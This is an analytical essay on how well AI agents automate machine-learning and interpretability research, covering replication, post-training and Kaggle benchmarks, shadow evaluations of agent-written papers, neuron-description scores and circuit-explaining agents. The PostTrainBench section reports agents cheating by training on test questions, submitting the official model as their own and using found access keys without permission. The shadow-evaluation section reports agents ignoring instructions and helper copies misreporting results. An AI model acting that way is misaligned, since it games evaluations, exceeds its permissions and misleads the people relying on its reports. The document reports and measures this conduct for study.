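Scores on the interpretability paper were below the benchmark average in six of the nine rows and above it in three. They averaged 9.2% across all nine rows, compared with 11.0% for the whole benchmark. Most of these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three attempts at the paper in the standard harness scored 7.5%, 22.2% and 24.5%, and the three o1 attempts that averaged 30.3% ranged from 19.7% to 44.0%.

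A single paper is also weak evidence about a whole field, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score varied widely between papers, from 5% to 41%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With a threshold of two standard errors, detecting a 10-point difference from the other 19 papers would take about four interpretability papers, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about forty. The PaperBench results show no sign that interpretability papers are unusually hard to replicate, but a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

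Replication also leaves out much of what makes interpretability difficult. The paper already describes the mechanism, so the agent has to rebuild the experiments but doesn't have to work out what is happening inside the model. The scores are evidence of how well AI could do one coding-heavy part of interpretability in early 2025, but not of how fast it was improving.

### Improving a score by any method

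MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The agent can use any method. A program scores the result with the competition's own metric and ranks it against the human leaderboard, which is a useful reference because the people on it were trying to win. But Starace and colleagues point out that many of the competitions are old and fairly simple, so a high rank is only weak evidence that an agent could do current machine-learning research.

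*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what AI companies do. It tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics chip, but no training data or starter code. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice.

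In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the base model Gemma-3-4B at writing short programs. It found a dataset online, filtered out examples that overlapped with the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, with 38% done. Claude cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again in the remaining time. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37%, and the calls to Claude cost less than $5.

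The overall score is a weighted average across the benchmarks. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 23.2%. The untouched base models scored 7.5%, and the assistant versions their developers released scored 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap between the two.

The official versions aren't strictly an expert baseline, because their developers had far more computing power, typically thousands of GPU hours, and were training general-purpose models. The agents could focus on one benchmark at a time, which was sometimes enough to beat the official versions on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on tool use, whereas Google's official version scored 67%.

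When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training, so better prompting alone achieved about two thirds of the best agent's gain. Base models often fail because they don't give their answers in the expected format, and examples help with that.

Some of the agents also cheated. They trained on the test questions, submitted the official version of the model instead of their own, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect the first two kinds of cheating and gave those runs the base model's score.

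### How fast PostTrainBench scores have risen

*PostTrainBench* includes results for models released several months apart, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) adds newer ones for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B.

| Agent's model | Base models tested | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All four | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All four | 23.2% | 36% |
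| GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-4B | 27.5% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3-4B | 36.5% | 79% |

The score rose by 13 points in about five months, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 32 points a year. This estimate is shaky because Sonnet is a cheaper line of models than Opus, so part of the increase comes from switching lines. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November instead gives 6 points in three months, or 24 a year, but that model's score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. The OpenAI models that Rank and colleagues tested hardly improved, going from 19.7% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max to 20.2% for GPT-5.4.

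The newer results suggest that progress continued. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Qwen3-4B would put it most of the way to the official version's score, and the benchmark is still not saturated. But this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, which were based on four base models, and Qwen3-4B might respond better to training than the other three. The gap also varies by task. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version on tool use, with 93.5% against 84%, but scored only 14% on creative writing, compared with 49% for the official version.

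Changes to the harness can look like progress in the models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one, a difference nearly as large as the gain from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents more structure, such as a tree of past attempts at preparing data or a fixed workflow for planning, training and evaluation. These gains are real automation, but they reflect what people have built around the model as well as what the model can do.

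Scores rose by 60 points a year on CORE-Bench and by 24 to 32 on PostTrainBench. These rates can't be compared directly, for the reasons in the first section, but both show that AI systems have improved substantially within a year or so on tasks whose results a program can score.

### Handing an agent an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research whose results no program can score. One existing approach is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Some have passed review. In 2025 a workshop's reviewers scored one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system above the acceptance threshold, and the developers of another system, Zochi, reported that a major language-research conference had accepted one of its papers, with some human help on the manuscript.

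Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Conference reviewing is very inconsistent. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

Their alternative is the shadow evaluation. They find researchers who have written a paper but not yet published it, give an agent the paper's main question, and ask the researchers to review what the agent produces. The agent can't have seen the answer in its training data or find it online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

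They ran this on two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The Personas question was whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour can be split into separate traits that researchers can control individually by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The TabPFN question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had access to such a model's activations and had to design a detector for when the model has become less accurate on new data.

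Both projects study what happens inside a model, though neither is a circuit analysis. The Personas question is close to steering, but the intervention changes the weights instead of the activations. Unlike results from RE-Bench or the Kaggle competitions, these results are therefore relevant to interpretability as well as to machine-learning research in general.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, full web access and six days, including a one-day extension. It could delegate work to other copies of the model and ask one of them to review the paper like a conference referee. The evaluators intervened only to help with practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the harness, and to ask at the end for clearer writing.

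The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. This surprised the collaborators. Nine of the eleven whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper got a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject"). David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the TabPFN agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that didn't. Both reviewers found some of the agents' minor results interesting.

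### What went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after small experiments with synthetic or hand-picked data. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and didn't try a fundamentally new one in the remaining 110.

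Criticism didn't help the agents fix their projects. The AI referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. For example, it pointed out that the Personas agent had chosen traits that made its task as easy as possible. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model, without the failed attempts in its context, but they rarely did.

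The agents also managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit for model calls unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own referee. As the runs went on, the agents increasingly ignored their instructions. Both final papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

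Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Helper copies of the model misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five.

The collaborators disagree about whether to call the underlying weakness a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a failure to let go of early conclusions. It doesn't seem to be a general inability to assess research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, sometimes more accurately than human experts. In that experiment, though, the better idea was by definition the one that did better on the benchmark.

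A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 suggests that having such a score makes a big difference. Agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

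People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, these agents had as much freedom over their methods as those in the shadow evaluations, and they did far better. The most likely explanation is that they could check after each experiment whether they were making progress, but the projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

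### How much the shadow evaluations can show

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either could have made them harsher than an ordinary referee. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were bad enough for this not to matter, and they released the reviews so that other experts can judge. The AI referee, which had no competing paper, was also negative, although one of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviews give limited support to the reviewers' verdict, because the sample had no good paper to test whether the tools would recognise one.

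The sample is also tiny. Before the experiment, the median collaborator gave an agent a 30% chance of producing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. Even if that estimate were exactly right, two agents would both be rejected about half the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes in both logs are better evidence than the two rejections themselves.

The study also had no human researcher try to answer the questions in six days. It compared the agents with published research that took months and used much more computing power, so it remains unclear how far the agents were behind what a skilled researcher could do in the same time. More time might not have helped the agents, given how much of their budget they left unused.

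A better harness or model might have helped. The bug in OpenClaw made the TabPFN agent lose its working context 14 times and the Personas agent five times. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one properly. It improved on the earlier agent by finding a real-world dataset to work with, but most of the other failures were the same. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

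The evaluators' views are another possible source of bias. In a separate essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI, which the paper describes as doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They had to make many decisions about which questions to use and how to interpret the logs. To limit bias, they recruited collaborators with different expectations and reported where they disagreed.

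These results are evidence of how capable AI was in mid-2026, but not of how fast it was improving. Agents without extended reasoning had done worse in trial runs on the same two questions, but they used the same model, so the difference doesn't measure progress between model generations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models and more papers. Measuring the rate of progress will be slow because each round needs unpublished papers, authors willing to share them, and days of expert review.

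## Scores for machine-written descriptions of neurons and features

One interpretability task, writing a short description of what a neuron or an SAE feature responds to, has been scored automatically since 2023. A language model can describe every neuron in a network, and software can score every description. If the scores from successive studies formed a trend, they would be the natural counterpart to METR's time horizons.

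### The simulation score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set up the first large test at OpenAI. They studied neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4, the explainer, texts that made the neuron very active, along with its activation at each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron. A second language model, the simulator, predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a text from the description and the text alone.

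The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and a score of 0 means they are no use.

For an example, take a feature that EleutherAI, an open-source research group, discusses on its blog. The feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text is "Please stop. I won't stop now", and two explainers have offered different descriptions. (The numbers are invented.)

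| | Please | stop | I | won't | stop | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For the first description, the numerator is 66.7 and the two sums in the denominator are 83.3 and 133.3, which gives a score of 0.63. The second description scores 1. Squaring a score gives the share of the variation in activity that the predictions account for, so 0.63 corresponds to 40% and 0.8 to 64%.

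The scores depend on the test text. If it were only "I won't stop now", both descriptions would score 1, even though the first is too broad. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall for this reason. It rewards a description for covering the texts that activate a feature, but penalises it less for also covering texts that don't.

In 2023, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a task no team of people would have attempted. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the project. Most of the others scored poorly. Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's.

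### New objects and new metrics

Within five months, many researchers had turned from neurons to features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer language model and extracted features that were much easier to understand than its neurons. A human rater scored both on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Because the rater and scale were the same, the whole difference came from the choice of what to describe.

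Another group, at MIT, worked on the system that writes the descriptions. Their benchmark FIND (2023) consists of functions that imitate parts of a network, including some made to behave like neurons. An agent that can't see inside a function has to choose inputs, observe the outputs and describe what the function does. The designers wrote the functions, so they could grade each description against a correct answer, which studies of real neurons lack. An agent based on GPT-4 failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. It usually got the overall behaviour right but missed exceptions that applied to a small range of inputs.

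The same group's MAIA (2024) applied this approach to real neurons in image models. MAIA is a language model with tools for generating and editing images, so it can test hypotheses by, for example, removing the hat from a photograph of a dog and checking whether the neuron is still active. The researchers scored each description by generating images that it implied should or shouldn't activate the neuron, then measuring the neuron's response. MAIA's descriptions did about as well as those of human experts.

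GPT-4 did worse than people in 2023 and MAIA matched them a year later, but the two results are not directly comparable. The first comparison involved words and the second involved pictures, and they used different scores and different people. MAIA could also run experiments, whereas GPT-4 only read examples that someone else had selected.

EleutherAI used two alternatives to simulation scoring, called detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the description and a set of texts, and decides for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the evaluator highlights some tokens in each text, and the model decides whether they fit the description. Both methods take less compute than simulation because the model gives one answer per text instead of a number for every token. Using these scores, EleutherAI's researchers found that SAE features were easier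 to describe than neurons.

The difficulty of detection depends on which inactive texts the evaluator includes. Suppose five of ten texts activate the "won't stop" feature. If the other five are random, they probably don't contain "stop", so a model given the description "the word 'stop'" would sort all ten correctly. If the other five all contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't", a model using the same description would mark every text as active and get only five of the ten right.

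In 2024, the research organisation Transluce returned to scoring neuron descriptions by simulation, this time in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained one model to write descriptions and another to simulate neuron activations, rather than only prompting a general-purpose model. It also generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that scored best. These changes raised the scores and kept the cost low.

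Two of the changes make the scores hard to compare with those from 2023. A better simulator predicts more accurately from the same description, so the score can rise although the description hasn't changed. Keeping the best of several candidates also raises the score without any improvement in the describer. If each candidate independently had a 20% chance of passing some threshold, at least one of five would pass 67% of the time.

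### From describing neurons to describing activations

Some newer models describe activations directly. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher might ask what the other model is about to output, or whether it has learned a word that it was trained not to reveal. A natural language autoencoder has one part that turns an activation into text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, so the text has to contain most of the information in the activation.

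Oracles and natural language autoencoders, like Transluce's describer, are models trained to describe a network's internals, but they do a different task. A neuron description is a claim about when one part of the network is active across all inputs, while an oracle's answer is about the network's state at one moment. Researchers can score an oracle on questions with known answers, and a natural language autoencoder on how closely it rebuilds the activation. Neither score measures whether automatic neuron descriptions are better in 2026 than they were in 2023.

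### How many neurons are legible

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata started the 2023 OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He recalls that the project found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, or roughly 5,200, interpretable by its most generous measure.

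Cammarata's new figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and the two signs can mean different things, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary.

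Much of the essay is about why neurons that look like random mixtures may not be. Cammarata's main explanation is that a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A describer given only the strongest examples from the end of training might describe the neuron as detecting two unrelated things.

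Tools can create the same impression. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to be active in unrelated places. In many of them it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", but his tool didn't show this because it only used the preceding text. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes another case, in which a neuron in a frontier model was active on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr". A describer that can decode web addresses and read Bengali has a much better chance of finding the common element.

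Cammarata also warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on how much weak activity an auditor includes and what counts as one topic. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and his associates, which could reasonably be counted as one topic or several. Cammarata writes that he included a single number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

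Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

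In a technical companion paper published that November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write neuron descriptions and tested them in four ways. The first two were detection and simulation. The third, mode classification, concerns a neuron's modes, which are groups of occasions when similar parts of the network drive its activity. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. The fourth, input synthesis, tests a description by using it to write new inputs for the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in the network. This control matters because average description scores often can't distinguish learned features from artifacts, as researchers found when they trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

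Even if most neurons have one meaning, describing everything a model does could take more work as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction by the largest model would therefore require many more descriptions, however clear each one was.

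### Do the scores form a trend?

Identifying a trend requires measuring the same thing repeatedly. The table lists the main studies, what each one described, and how it judged success.

| Study | What it described | Subject model | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, May 2023 | Neurons | GPT-2 XL | Correlation of predicted and real activations | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
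| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Neurons and SAE features | One-layer language model | Human rating from 0 to 14 | Median 0 for neurons, 12 for features |
| FIND, 2023 | Artificial functions | None | Agreement with the known function | Almost half described inaccurately |
| MAIA, 2024 | Neurons | Image models | Activity on newly generated images | Similar to human experts |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | SAE features and neurons | Language models | Detection and fuzzing | Features easier to describe than neurons |
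| Transluce, 2024 | Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correlation, with a trained simulator | Higher scores from trained models |
| Cammarata, October 2026 | Neuron poles | Qwen3-32B | Judgment of whether a pole has one main job | About 90% |

No two rows share the same object, subject model and measure, so the last column can't be plotted as a curve. thezvi makes the same objection to readers who treated 1.7% and 90% as a jump between comparable quantities.

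Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 work. Using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points. The model's neurons haven't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% can't come from newer models being easier to understand. It must come from better descriptions, a more lenient criterion, or both.

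The criterion became more lenient. To do well in 2023, a short description had to let a simulator predict how a neuron's activity varied from token to token. For the 2026 figure, the neuron's activity only needs to have one main meaning. In the example above, "the word 'stop'" names a single recognisable topic, but it scores 0.63 on simulation, below the 0.8 mark. A neuron with an obvious meaning can also be hard to predict if it is active in only some of the places where that meaning occurs.

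Researchers could measure how much each of the two causes contributed. OpenAI released its descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, so a researcher could have a 2026 model describe the same neurons and score its descriptions with the 2023 simulator and texts. Any increase in the scores would come from the describer. No published study appears to have done this for a series of models released over several years.

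The original project comes closest to a fixed test. Bills and colleagues varied the explainer but kept the scoring method the same, and OpenAI reports that the average score rose with the explainer's capabilities, although even GPT-4 scored below the human contractors. This is good evidence that more capable models write better descriptions. But the experiment stopped with GPT-4 in 2023, and comparing models of different ability on a single date doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, check them against the neuron and revise its description, so part of any later gain could come from a better procedure rather than a better model.

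Gains from better objects to describe are easier to identify. One example is the jump from 0 to 12 in Bricken and colleagues' ratings. Another comes from Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons when he and others first studied it. After he retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Such changes make interpretability research easier, but they aren't automation, because they would help a human describer too. Machine-learning benchmarks have no close equivalent to this change in what the AI has to describe, since tasks such as METR's stay the same while the AI models change.

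The description scores therefore support the claim that AI systems can write a first description of every neuron or feature in a model, and almost nobody would now do this by hand. The scores also suggest that descriptions have improved since 2023, because more capable explainers did better on the one test that held everything else constant. They don't give a doubling time or any other rate to compare with METR's four months.

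### Predicting a neuron's activity without knowing its role

A description can score well and still leave out what the neuron does for the model. The simulation score compares the description with the texts that activate the neuron, but doesn't measure how the neuron affects later parts of the network.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions from the OpenAI project in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation changed how the model handled that concept, as it should if the neuron represents it. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

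In a newer example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to say "John". The neuron does this both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description from Transluce's project covers what activates the neuron and doesn't mention "John". Password cracking and the Gospels look unrelated from the inputs alone, because what they have in common is the output.

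A weak causal effect doesn't prove a description wrong, because if several neurons do the same job, changing any one of them may have little effect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This weakens the second result of the 2023 test but not the first, since redundancy can't explain why a neuron is active on texts that don't match its description.

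The other reply is to describe the neuron's output as well. Bills and colleagues had already tried scoring a description by what happens when the neuron is switched off. Shone and Dunlap instead translate the vector that a neuron adds to the network into the words it makes more likely. By this measure, neurons looked clearer than earlier work had suggested, and a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

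Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested whether this kind of knowledge is useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using their automatic descriptions, the texts that activate them and the words they promote. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The steering result is causal evidence that the selected neurons had the right role, but it doesn't validate descriptions based on inputs alone, because the selection also used information about outputs.

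According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects takes part in something dangerous only when a neuron for socks is also active. Even if the descriptions of both neurons were correct, a reader would still miss the danger. Finding it requires working out how components act together, which is the task Khan and colleagues set for their circuit-explaining agents.

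## Agents that investigate circuits and hidden behaviours

Researchers have to find a circuit's components before they can explain how the circuit works. They automated the search for components about three years before anyone tested agents on explaining circuits, and they did it without language models.

ACDC, a method published in 2023, finds a circuit by removing unimportant connections between a model's components. The program starts with all the connections and tests them one at a time. It replaces each connection's value with the value from an altered prompt, as in activation patching, and deletes the connection if the model's output barely changes.

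Attribution patching is faster because it estimates these effects instead of measuring each one. If a is an activation on the original prompt and a′ is its value on the altered prompt, then

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × slope

where the slope is how quickly the model's output score changes with that activation. A single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so thousands of estimates cost little more than a few ordinary runs. The estimates are less accurate where the output doesn't change in a straight line.

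Software can also check a circuit by switching off everything outside it and measuring how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Explanations have no such test and remain mostly manual. Automated circuit finding is also poor evidence of how fast AI is taking over interpretability, because better language models don't improve either method.

### Circuits with known answers

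In June 2026, Khan and colleagues published AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for agents that explain circuits. It uses circuits that people designed, so the correct explanations are known.

Each circuit began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with each step in a known component. The compiled weights look unnatural, so InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, trained a second network to carry out the same steps in corresponding components. Khan and colleagues traced each component of that network back to the program and wrote down its role.

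The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components in total, or about two per circuit. Most circuits are tiny, and the largest has ten components. An agent receives a circuit and five input-output examples. It has to describe each component, assign it one of five role tags, and state what task the whole circuit performs.

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, which studies one component at a time in three stages:

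1. **Observe:** The agent plans what to record, writes code to record it, and summarises the results.
2. **Hypothesise:** It proposes a role for the component.
3. **Validate:** It designs an intervention, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it returns to the second stage and takes the failed hypothesis into account.

After three failed hypotheses, the agent keeps the latest one as a tentative answer and moves on. It sees the list of role tags only at the end, so the tags can't restrict its hypotheses.

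One of the circuits is the small network from the first section, which computes the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. For the input "c, x, a", its MLP block marks the symbols 0, 1 and 0. Its attention head averages the marks up to each position, so the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3.

HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded the MLP block's output for several symbols. The output for x was about 2.65 from the outputs for other symbols, which were within 0.07 of each other. The agent hypothesised that the block detects x. To test this, it replaced the block's output for an x with its output for another symbol, and the model's answer moved about 97% of the way to what it would be for that symbol. The reverse replacement had an effect of 99%. The agent correctly chose the tag "indicator".

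HyVE correctly described the attention head as computing the running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all positions so far. If it attended only to the x's, it would average only 1s, so it would output 1 as soon as an x had appeared. One of HyVE's plans for testing the head was to replace its output with an average value and see how the model's answers changed. That experiment could show that the head matters for the task, but not how it divides its attention.

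### How good the explanations were

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four models. Two language models graded the descriptions and the statements of the task, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human raters' grades.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
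| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the tags apply only to MLP blocks and the other two only to attention heads, and a component's name shows which type it is. Always answering "mapper" for an MLP block and "aggregator" for an attention head would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Claude's 79% is about two fifths of the way from that score to a perfect one, and Qwen's 67% is hardly better than the simple rule.

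An agent can sometimes guess the task from the five examples without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed stages. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the model.

Description quality is therefore the best measure of how well the agents explained the circuits. The highest score was 0.59, so many descriptions were wrong or only partly right, even though the circuits were very small and the agents didn't have to find them.

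The three stronger models were good at forming hypotheses and worse at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, nearly all their hypotheses followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as mixing up the dimensions of an array. Models that code better should therefore explain circuits better, at least until experiment design becomes the main limit.

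Khan and colleagues also used HyVE to study how a naturally trained model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". They chose ten components, including four that look important but have little effect on the answer. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They judged six of GPT-5.4's correct, three partly correct and one wrong.

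In one case, Claude first guessed that an attention head was a main route for the third number. Switching the head off made no difference, so Claude proposed that it was a backup. Claude then switched it off together with two other heads that do the same job, and the model's accuracy fell further than when only those two were off. A describer that only reads a fixed set of results could not have run these experiments.

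Gemini had the best description and task scores on the benchmark, but it got one of the ten Llama components right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as the cause of the answer because the component's activity matched the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's poor result on Llama suggests that success on small designed circuits may not carry over to real ones.

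The benchmark runs cost $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit for the three proprietary models. The results are evidence of the level of automation in early 2026, but they don't show how fast automation is progressing, because the three strong models came out at about the same time and Qwen is a much smaller model.

### Using published explanations as the answer key

For naturally trained networks, researchers usually grade an agent's explanation against a published one. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 components. In one task, called indirect object identification, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In another, it has to keep track of which object is in which box.

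Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It could look at where a head attends, patch activations, and identify the words a component's output makes more likely. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to tell them apart, often with new prompts. When one head seemed to pick out the person receiving a gift, the agent tested this with other verbs and with a sentence about a company and its client. On average it used 14 tool calls over four or five rounds for each component.

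For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and had it describe each component in one pass. A second language model, GPT-5, matched every explanation to one of the published descriptions.

The agent did no better overall than the one-pass baseline. Explanations from both often matched the published ones, but not consistently. The extra experiments may have added little, or the scoring may have been too coarse to detect what they added. There is some evidence that the scoring was too coarse. Each analysis sorts its components into only two to seven groups, so the judge had few descriptions to choose between. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". One of the two published groups contains all the MLP blocks and the other contains all the attention heads, so a component's type is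 enough to identify its group.

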